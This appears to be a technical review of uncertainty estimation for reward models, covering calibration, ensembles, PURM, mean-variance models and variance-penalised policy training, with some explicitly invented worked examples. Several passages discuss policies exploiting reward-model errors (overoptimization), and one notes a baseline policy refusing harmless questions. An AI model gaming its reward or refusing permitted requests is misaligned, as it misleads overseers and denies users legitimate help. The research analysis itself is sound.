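Careless votes can make an accurate model look overconfident. Suppose 90 percent of people prefer answer A, but annotators click the wrong button 10 percent of the time. A will then get 82 percent of the votes, and a model that correctly predicts 90 percent will look overconfident by 8 percentage points. Without a correction, a calibration test measures how well a model predicts votes, including the mistaken ones. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) proposes a correction that estimates each annotator's error rates from repeated annotations.

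### Counting confident mistakes

ECE does not use the variance of an ensemble at all if the developer computes probabilities from the members' average score. To test that variance, *RewardUQ* turns each score into an interval, the average score plus or minus β times the uncertainty. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two answers do not overlap. Here is an invented result for 100 pairs:

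| | Confident | Not confident |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 45 | 30 |
| Wrong | 5 | 20 |

The model ranks 75 percent of all pairs correctly, but 90 percent of those on which it is confident. Wider intervals would reduce the five confident mistakes, and also the 45 confident successes, so neither number means much without the other. *RewardUQ* combines them in a ranking score:

score = confident and right / (right + 0.2 × wrong) − confident and wrong / (wrong + 0.2 × right)

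In the example, this is 45/80 − 5/40, or about 0.44.

The intervals also give an upper and a lower bound on each preference probability. *RewardUQ* measures how far the observed frequencies fall outside these bounds, and calls the result expected bound calibration error. Bounds of 0 and 100 percent can never be wrong, so wide bounds can produce a low error without being informative.

Checking whether score intervals overlap is a questionable way to test an ensemble's confidence, because offsets between the members' scores widen the intervals even when the members agree on every margin (the difference between two responses' scores). *RewardUQ* includes a centring term in its loss to prevent this, but the best settings found for the ensemble of heads left the term out for three of the ten starting models. Measuring the spread of the margins instead of the scores would avoid the problem.

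### What RewardUQ found

*RewardUQ* is the broadest comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models so far. It covers four methods, all of them aimed at model uncertainty.

| Method | What it trains | Where the uncertainty comes from | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | 20 small two-layer heads on a frozen language model | Spread of the heads' scores | 32B |
| LoRA ensemble | 8 low-rank adapters, each with its own head | Spread of the adapters' scores | 4B |
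| Dropout | One language model, using DPO | Spread of the implied rewards when random parts of the final representation are switched off, 20 times over | 4B |
| Bayesian linear head | One linear layer on a frozen language model | How poorly the training comparisons cover the answer's representation | 32B |

The ETH Zurich team started with two families of models. They used general-purpose Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which are Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters already trained as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. The team chose each method's settings on UltraFeedback, which has 62,000 training comparisons, and then repeated the training on datasets of 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons. All the final results are for RewardBench.

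The Bayesian head had the best ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it after training on UltraFeedback. Model size and the choice of starting model affected the score most. The two methods that freeze the language model did much better when they started from Skywork's reward models than from general Qwen3 models. When all methods started from general models, the LoRA ensemble and dropout did better than the frozen methods. The ranking score improved less and less as models grew. The team attributes this to overconfidence, because confident mistakes fell more slowly than confident successes rose.

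Calibration was similar across methods. ECE typically stayed below 0.10 and bound calibration error below 0.04, though bound calibration error rose sharply for the ensemble of heads at 32 billion parameters. Some of this similarity comes from how the team selected settings, since they first excluded any with an ECE above 0.05 or a bound calibration error above 0.01 on the validation data.

The similar ECEs give little reason to expect an ensemble to improve calibration. The Bayesian head's average score comes from ordinary RankNet training of a linear layer with a penalty on large weights, and its uncertainty estimate does not affect its ECE. The head therefore serves as a RankNet baseline, and the ensembles had no clear advantage over it.

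The ranking scores are harder to interpret because they depend on how wide the intervals were set, as well as on the quality of each method's estimates. The intervals extended two standard deviations either side of the average for the ensemble of heads and for dropout, but only half a standard deviation for the Bayesian head. It would be fairer to adjust β, the number of standard deviations, until every method is confident about the same share of pairs, and then compare their mistakes.

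*RewardUQ* did not test mean-variance models or train any policies, so its results provide no direct evidence about the uncertainty-aware ranking loss or overoptimization.

### Reversing a known share of the labels

A developer can add a known amount of label uncertainty by reversing some of the training labels. The uncertainty estimate should rise as the share of reversed labels approaches 50 percent and fall beyond it, because most labels then support the reversed order.

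Sun and colleagues ran this test on PURM and two ensembles, one made of five separate Bradley–Terry models and the other a model with several heads. PURM's uncertainty rose and fell as it should, but neither ensemble's did. However, they measured PURM's uncertainty by the average overlap between answers' score distributions, which also depends on the distance between the means, while for the ensembles they used the standard deviation or variance of an answer's scores.

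The table gives the ideal result of training on pairs that everyone agreed on before the reversals. In the last column, both of PURM's standard deviations are fixed at 1, so the variance can't depend on the labels.

| Labels reversed | RankNet margin | RankNet probability for the truly preferred answer | PURM overlap, fixed variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | 90% | 0.35 |
| 25% | 1.10 | 75% | 0.76 |
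| 50% | 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 75% | −1.10 | 25% | 0.76 |
| 90% | −2.20 | 10% | 0.35 |

The overlap passes the test even if the model doesn't learn the variance. An ordinary RankNet model also passes if the developer treats a probability close to 50 percent as uncertain. The experiment therefore doesn't show that PURM's variance can be used to recognise noisy labels.

It also doesn't count against the ensembles, because their disagreement is not meant to measure label noise. *RewardUQ* describes how to separate the two kinds of uncertainty using entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the label is. The average entropy of the members' individual predictions reflects label uncertainty, and the additional entropy of their pooled prediction reflects disagreement between them. If every member learned the probabilities in the table, the average entropy would rise from 0.33 with 10 percent of labels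 reversed to 0.69 with 50 percent reversed, and the additional entropy would stay at zero. The uncertainty estimate of *RewardUQ*'s Bayesian head wouldn't change either, because its formula uses only the answers' representations, not which answer won.

Reversing labels at random throughout the data tests only the average level of uncertainty. A stricter test would reverse labels for one kind of request, such as programming questions, and check that uncertainty rises only there.

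### Finding the pairs that divide people

Real disagreements between annotators are a harder test than artificially reversed labels. Zhang and colleagues took 500 held-out pairs from each of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and measured how well reward models could identify those with significantly diverging preferences. They used AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen contested pair gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen pair on which people agreed, so guessing gives 0.5.

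For models with a single score, a smaller margin meant higher uncertainty. For mean-variance models, uncertainty was high when the gap between the means was small compared with the standard deviations. The weight given to the standard deviations was tuned on separate pairs. The last model in the table predicts how annotators would distribute their ratings from 1 to 5, and its uncertainty is high for answers likely to get both 1s and 5s.

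| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all votes | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Nemotron, 70B, single score | 63.8% | 0.400 | | |
| Mean-variance, winners only | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean-variance, ties and strengths | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
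| Predicted ratings | | | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The better of the two mean-variance models was trained on every grade of preference. During training, a score difference of less than 0.5 counted as a tie, a difference from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and a larger difference as a significant preference. These limits fix the unit of the scale and help the model distinguish indifference from conflicting preferences. The other model was trained only on which response won, using Thurstone's form of the loss, and did worse on both tasks.

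This is the most direct evidence that a learned variance can reflect human disagreement, but the effect is modest. Suppose 11 percent of pairs are contested, the share of MultiPref pairs with significant preferences in both directions. If the uncertainties of contested and agreed pairs are normally distributed with equal spread, then at an AUROC of 0.615, flagging the most uncertain fifth of pairs would find slightly less than a third of the contested ones. About 17 percent of the flagged pairs would be contested, compared with 11 percent overall. With 500 test pairs, the AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.03 to 0.04, so this test can't distinguish the two mean-variance models on HelpSteer2.

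The single-score models did worse than guessing because they tended to give contested pairs larger margins than agreed ones. Annotators can hardly have strong opposing preferences unless two answers differ a lot, and a reward model may respond to the same differences. Treating a large margin as a sign of disagreement would raise Nemotron's 0.400 to 0.600, close to the best mean-variance result on MultiPref. Zhang and colleagues tuned a weight for the mean-variance models but didn't tune a comparable rule for the others, so the table overstates the benefit of the variance. The accuracies also show no ranking benefit, since the better mean-variance model beat Bradley–Terry with majority labels by only 0.1 points on each dataset.

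The model that predicted ratings did best on HelpSteer2, where it could learn from each annotator's own rating. Zhang and colleagues then used it to search WildBench, a set of test prompts for chatbots, and read the 50 prompts it marked as most divisive. For 21 of them, some chatbots complied and others refused, and another 8 could be read in several ways. They did not read a random sample for comparison, so we can't tell how many more such prompts, if any, the search found than chance would.

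Asking a general language model how confident it is may not help identify where people disagree. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) compared six models' stated confidence with the spread of five people's politeness ratings on 498 requests. No correlation was stronger than 0.14, and the only statistically significant ones showed slightly higher confidence where people disagreed more.

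### Unfamiliar subjects and languages

Held-out pairs from the training dataset can't show whether a model's uncertainty rises on outputs unlike its training data. Sun and colleagues therefore compared the Chat category of RewardBench with five less familiar datasets: two of mathematics, one of legal questions, one in Chinese and one in Japanese. PURM's uncertainty was lower on Chat than on the unfamiliar data, while both ensembles gave similar values across all the data. Sun and colleagues did not repeat the experiments to measure variation between runs.

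Overlap depends on the distance between two answers' mean scores as well as on their variances. With standard deviations of 1, two answers whose means are 4 apart have an overlap of 0.14, and two whose means are 1 apart have an overlap of 0.88. PURM ranks 96 percent of Chat pairs correctly, so it probably gives those answers widely separated means. It may give legal answers similar means, which would raise the overlap even if their predicted variances were no larger. RewardBench's Chat Hard category would make a good control, because its pairs are in English and concern everyday requests, yet PURM ranks only half of them correctly. If the overlap were as high there as on legal questions, it would be reflecting close scores rather than unfamiliar subjects.

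The ensembles' result is more worrying, because detecting unfamiliar inputs is their main purpose. But the standard deviation of raw scores is a poor test of them, because constant offsets between members can hide differences in how closely they agree on the score margins between responses. This happened in the reward models that Banerjee and colleagues trained.

Lou and colleagues got a better result from URME, whose members share a scale because they learn from ratings. They used numerical calculations as unfamiliar inputs, reasoning that language models are bad at them. Both the predicted variances and the gaps between members were larger for calculations than for ordinary data. But calculations may be difficult for a reward model even when they are familiar, so the increase could reflect either difficulty or unfamiliarity. Sun and colleagues' test also left two possible explanations.

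Lou and colleagues also checked whether uncertainty predicts mistakes, which matters most to someone who wants to use the scores. On 2,000 held-out prompts, accuracy was higher when they discarded answers with high uncertainty. They did not compare this with discarding the pairs that have the smallest margins, which any RankNet model allows without extra computation. For example, a model might rank 85 percent of pairs correctly after a developer discards the half with the highest variance, and 88 percent after the developer instead discards the half with the smallest margins. The variance would then help predict mistakes, but the developer would do better with the margin.

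## Using the uncertainty when selecting answers or training a policy

Once the reward model is trained, a developer can ignore the variance and score each output by its mean reward. The example code for HPSv3 does this, and so do Huang and colleagues when they use R²LR to train two image models, Qwen-Image and FLUX.2-klein-4B.

A developer who wants to choose whichever of two answers would please the majority needs only their means. In both PURM and Thurstone's form, the answer with the higher mean is always the one that most people are predicted to prefer, whatever the variances are.

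When two candidate answers have the same mean reward, their variances affect which is more likely to beat a third answer. Suppose both means are 2 above that of the third answer, which has no variance. PURM predicts that a candidate with no variance wins 88 percent of the time and one with a standard deviation of 3 wins about 72 percent. If both means are 2 below the third answer's, the predictions are 12 and 28 percent, so the candidate with more variance is the better choice. Penalizing variance therefore makes sense when the candidates have higher means than the third answer, or when a bad answer does more harm than a good one does good.

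### Subtracting the standard deviation

The simplest penalty subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation:

penalised score = μ − λs

A quantile reward, which Fang and colleagues use, is the same rule written differently:

quantile reward = μ + Φ⁻¹(q) s

For q = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(q) is −1.28, so λ is 1.28 and the reward is the score that the answer would exceed 90 percent of the time. Setting q to 0.5 makes the reward the mean.

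Suppose a user wants a joke to end a speech at a colleague's retirement party. Answer A is a sharp joke about the boss, and answer B is a gentle one about golf.

| Answer | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus one standard deviation | 10 percent quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **3.0** | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| B | 2.5 | 0.5 | **2.0** | **1.9** |

The mean picks joke A, and both penalties pick joke B. The choice switches at λ = 1/3, so even a mild penalty is enough to change it. PURM predicts that about 57 percent of people would prefer A, so the penalty picks the joke that is predicted to be less popular.

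As with an ensemble, subtracting the variance instead of the standard deviation makes the choice depend on the scale of the scores, which comparisons don't determine in Thurstone's form. With a weight of 0.1 on the variance, A scores 2.60 and B scores 2.48. Doubling all means and standard deviations leaves every predicted preference unchanged, but A then scores 4.4 and B scores 4.9, so the choice switches to B.

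### PURM's overlap penalty

Sun and colleagues penalise overlap between score distributions instead of the standard deviation. They measure overlap with the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which is 1 for two identical distributions and approaches 0 as their means move apart. An answer's uncertainty u is the average overlap between its score distribution and those of the most recently scored answers (up to a million), and the penalised reward is μ − λu.

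The stated reason for using overlap is that a wide distribution far from all the others can still be ranked with confidence. This is correct for ranking, but it creates a problem during policy training. An answer that exploits an error in the reward model often has an unusually high score, and therefore little overlap with the rest. The table shows the penalised reward with λ = 10, the value used in the experiments, assuming every earlier answer has a mean of 0 and all standard deviations are 1.

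| Mean of the new answer | Overlap | Penalised reward |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.14 | −5.4 |
| −2 | 0.61 | −8.1 |
| 0 | 1.00 | −10.0 |
| 2 | 0.61 | −4.1 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 2.6 |

Raising the mean from 0 to 4 raises the penalised reward by 12.6, so the penalty amplifies high scores instead of restraining them. An answer well below average also gets more reward than an average one. In practice, the effect was weaker the more spread out the earlier scores were.

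### PURM's policy training

Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, on prompts from the training set of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of conversations about being helpful and harmless. GPT-4o-mini then compared each policy's answers to test-set prompts with GPT-4o's answers, in random order. The table gives each policy's highest win rate and the training step at which it occurred.

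| Reward used in training | Highest win rate | Step |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 14.6% | |
| Bradley–Terry | 49.1% | 640 |
| Bradley–Terry with artificially constructed extra pairs | 49.2% | 576 |
| Five-model ensemble, mean | 47.0% | 896 |
| Five-model ensemble, minimum | 50.3% | 896 |
| Five-model ensemble, penalised mean | 47.8% | 896 |
| One model with several heads, cautious rule | 40.7% | 832 |
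| PURM with overlap penalty | 54.7% | 960 |

PURM's policy improved for longer than the others and reached the highest win rate, 5.6 points above the Bradley–Terry policy. It also answered some harmless questions that the Bradley–Terry policy refused, including "How much alcohol can I drink per day?" and a question about how to get free clothes.

Without the penalty, PURM performed about as well as an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, so its slightly better accuracy on RewardBench brought no clear benefit. The improvement in policy training depended on the penalty. With λ = 50, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy.

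Penalising the plain standard deviation led to an earlier peak and a lower win rate than penalising overlap. This comparison may be unfair because overlap can't exceed 1 while a standard deviation has no upper limit, so a weight that suits one may be far too strong for the other. The paper does not describe a separate search for the standard deviation's weight.

The size of the gain is uncertain. Sun and colleagues report no error bars, saying that repeating the experiments would be too expensive. Comparing policies by their highest win rate over a whole run also favours whichever policy had a lucky checkpoint. All the steps in the table are multiples of 64, so if the evaluations were 64 steps apart, PURM's peak came only five evaluations after Bradley–Terry's.

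The judge may also be part of the problem, since it is surprising for a 3-billion-parameter model to beat GPT-4o more than half the time. The judge was instructed not to mark answers down for being long or cut off, and the published examples from both policies are long texts with numbered headings. The policies may have learned a style that GPT-4o-mini rates higher than people would.

A useful control would apply the overlap penalty to an ordinary RankNet model, with every standard deviation fixed at 1. If the resulting policy did as well as the one trained with learned variance, the benefit would come from reshaping the reward, and the learned variance would be unnecessary.

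### A Gaussian model that degraded quickly

The anchor experiments by Fang and colleagues seem to contradict PURM's result. They used 3-billion-parameter reward models trained on MultiPref to guide Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The larger reward model UltraRM-13b, as the gold model, scored the answers to 500 held-out prompts.

In best-of-n selection with up to 64 answers per prompt, the plain Gaussian model did about as well as Bradley–Terry with soft or hard labels, and the anchored models did better. In PPO training on 20,000 prompts, policies trained with the plain Gaussian model or hard-label Bradley–Terry soon fell in gold score, while policies trained with the anchored models kept high scores. Policies trained with soft-label Bradley–Terry did not degrade quickly, so in this experiment the simpler method of using vote shares was safer than adding a variance.

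The penalty most likely explains the difference from PURM. Fang and colleagues list no variance penalty in their PPO settings, which suggests that they trained the policy on the mean alone, and PURM also lost its advantage without its penalty. If so, both results suggest that predicting a variance does not protect a policy unless the reward uses it.

The scale of the scores may also have contributed. PPO usually maximises the reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting model. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β. Thurstone's form leaves the scale of the means free unless anchors fix it, so a plain Gaussian model could accidentally weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward. Hard labels would weaken it too, because they produce larger margins than soft ones. That would explain why the plain Gaussian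 and hard-label models degraded while soft-label Bradley–Terry did not. Comparing the policies at equal KL divergence, instead of after equal numbers of steps, would test this explanation.

Anchored models were also more accurate, since their extra labels came from strong outside models. A policy trained on a more accurate reward has fewer errors to exploit, whether or not the variance estimates are right.

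Fang and colleagues tested a penalty in best-of-n selection and found that selecting by lower quantiles of the anchored models' scores gave answers with higher average gold scores. This is the best evidence here that a predicted variance can improve selection. However, the gold model gives each answer a single score, with no disagreement. The variance probably helped because it was larger where the mean was less reliable, and the experiment can't show how people would feel about the chosen answers.

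### Limiting how far the policy moves

A developer can also leave the score alone and limit how far the policy moves towards uncertain answers. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, multiply the usual penalty on movement by the variance of each answer's reward:

objective = reward − s² × log(new probability of the answer / original probability)

They define risk as the probability that training leaves the policy no better than its starting model, judged by the true reward. Their theorem about this risk assumes that each estimated reward equals the true reward plus independent normal noise with a known variance. It compares two limits on the squared change in the answers' probabilities, one weighted by the noise variance and one unweighted. Under these assumptions, the weighted limit never has a higher risk than the unweighted one.

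The revised work by Banerjee and colleagues allows correlated noise and proves that weighting by the full covariance gives the lowest risk of any quadratic limit. The proof considers the direction in which the policy would move if it had the true rewards:

risk = Φ(−true improvement in that direction / standard deviation of its estimate)

The risk is 16 percent if the improvement equals its standard deviation and 2.3 percent if it is twice as large. The weighted limit maximises the ratio of improvement to standard deviation by relying more on answers whose rewards are known more precisely. The size of the step cancels out of this ratio, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a large improvement.

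For practical use, the revised method replaces the reward with a centred score:

score = (reward − c) / s²

Here c is the average reward for the prompt, weighted towards answers with less variance. If the two retirement jokes are the only options, A scores 0.12 and B scores −0.12. The policy still moves towards A, but slowly, whereas the earlier penalties favoured B. Adding a poor joke with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 changes the scores to 0.24 for A, 1.81 for B and −2.05 for the poor joke. The policy then moves mostly towards B, which is reliably better than the poor joke.

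Centring the rewards is essential because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. Dividing the raw rewards by the variance gives 0.75 for A and 10 for B. Subtracting 5 from both rewards before dividing gives −0.5 for A and −10 for B, which reverses their order. The 2025 paper's formula for the best policy uses the uncentred ratio. Solving the same problem with probabilities constrained to sum to 1 gives a baseline to subtract from the rewards before dividing, but the formula omits it.

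The guarantee covers only steps so small that no answer's probability can reach zero. The probability of a long answer is the product of hundreds of token probabilities, so it can be smaller than any positive number the computer can represent. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that no usable step satisfies the condition for a language model. They also draw only one answer per prompt, so c has to be an average over a batch of different prompts. The theorem therefore motivates the method for language models but does not provide a guarantee.

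It also assumes the variances are known. In one simulation, ignoring uncertainty gave a risk of 3.4 percent. Using variances estimated from five ensemble members reduced the risk to 2.3 percent, but using estimates from three members raised it to 5.2 percent.

### What the policy experiments found

The 2025 experiments compared 80 ordinary policies with 80 variance-aware ones for each of seven combinations of language model and reward source. Average true rewards were statistically indistinguishable, but the variance-aware method had lower risk in all seven combinations. Risk fell from 29 to 5 percent for GPT-2 with a ten-member ensemble, and the smallest drop was from 29 to 24 percent.

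A stronger overall limit on movement could explain part of this. In one setting with rewards from 1 to 100, the standard deviations had a variance of 17, so the average squared standard deviation was at least 17. If training followed the printed objective, the penalty on movement was, on average, at least 17 times as strong for the variance-aware policies as for the ordinary ones. Policies that hardly move will have similar results whatever errors the reward model makes. Comparing the variance-aware policies with an ordinary run under an equally strong constant penalty would show how much the individual variances add.

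The revised experiments are better controlled because they rescale the new scores to the size of the ordinary ones and compare policies within the same KL limit. Banerjee and colleagues used a reward model with twenty heads. Each run used one head's score as the reward and estimated the variance from the other nineteen. The table gives the risk, measured with a separate reward model trained on human preferences.

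| KL limit | Pythia 1.4B, ordinary | Pythia 1.4B, variance-aware | Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary | Qwen2.5 7B, variance-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15.5% | 14.8% | 27.7% | 7.0% |
| 1 | 16.2% | 16.3% | 36.3% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 20.2% | 18.7% | 47.2% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 26.7% | 21.5% | 55.3% | 5.2% |
| 8 | 37.8% | 24.7% | 64.3% | 4.7% |

The Qwen result is striking, especially since subtracting the variance from the reward hardly helped in the same experiment. But the exact percentages are doubtful. According to the text, the Qwen results rest on 18 to 20 samples, while a table in the appendix lists 60 to 69. For Pythia with a KL limit of 1, the paper reports 76 samples, but no whole number out of 76 gives 16.2 percent. A gap of 64 against 5 percent would be hard to attribute to chance even with 20 samples, so the direction of the Qwen result is more credible than its size.

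The reward models were also weak. On average, a head ranked 58.6 percent of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Caution helps most when the reward is this unreliable, so it should help less with a better reward model.

### When variance means that people disagree

The main objection to penalising predicted variance is that it may lower the scores of the wrong answers. If the variance measures disagreement among annotators, the penalty disfavours contested answers, including good ones. An answer with an invented statistic that fools every annotator has a high mean and a low variance, so the penalty has little effect on it. Ensemble disagreement is in principle a better reason for caution, because it is meant to show where the reward model lacks data.

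In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2024), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell argue for caution. They study "hidden context", information that affects people's choices but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they followed. An ordinary reward model averages over this context, which can hide one group's serious objection. Their method predicts a distribution of scores for each answer, either as a mean and variance or as probabilities for a series of score ranges.

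Their main experiment used the HH-RLHF data. Annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, and the reward models were trained on both without labels to distinguish them. An answer that helps with a dangerous request looks good by the first standard and bad by the second, so its scores should be widely spread. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, scoring by a low quantile favoured the harmful answer less often than an ordinary reward model did. There was little loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness. Caution was right here because the annotators who judged harmlessness had noticed a real danger.

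Zhang and colleagues found that annotators often disagree over length, formatting and the meaning of an unclear request. Penalising the resulting variance would steer a chatbot towards uncontroversial answers, even if many people would prefer something else. It might not make the chatbot safer, because annotators can also disagree about refusals. When a request is unclear, a clarifying question might serve users better than the least controversial guess.

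A normal distribution also can't represent whether the unusual reactions are good or bad. Suppose 80 percent of people would score one answer 5 and 20 percent would score it −5. For a second answer, 80 percent would score it 1 and 20 percent would score it 11. Both answers have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 4, so the normal 10 percent quantile is −2.1 for both, but the true 10 percent quantiles are −5 and 1. A mean-variance model penalises the answers equally, even though the first upsets a minority and the second delights one. A model that predicts probabilities for score ranges could distinguish them if its training data contained enough information about individual reactions.

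In their 2025 experiments, Banerjee and colleagues asked language models to represent a diverse population judging the aesthetic value of a text, and to return a wider range of scores where people would disagree more. They defined the true reward as the midpoint of that range, which treats disagreement as noise around a single correct score. Under that definition, limiting a policy's movement towards contested texts reduces risk. It does not necessarily make readers better off, because a poem that half of them love and half dislike can have the same midpoint as one that leaves everyone indifferent.

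A developer could apply the penalty only where scoring an answer too high is much worse than scoring it too low. An answer about drug doses that a fifth of doctors consider dangerous deserves a lower score even if the rest like it, but the same split over a retirement joke might only show that people have different senses of humour.
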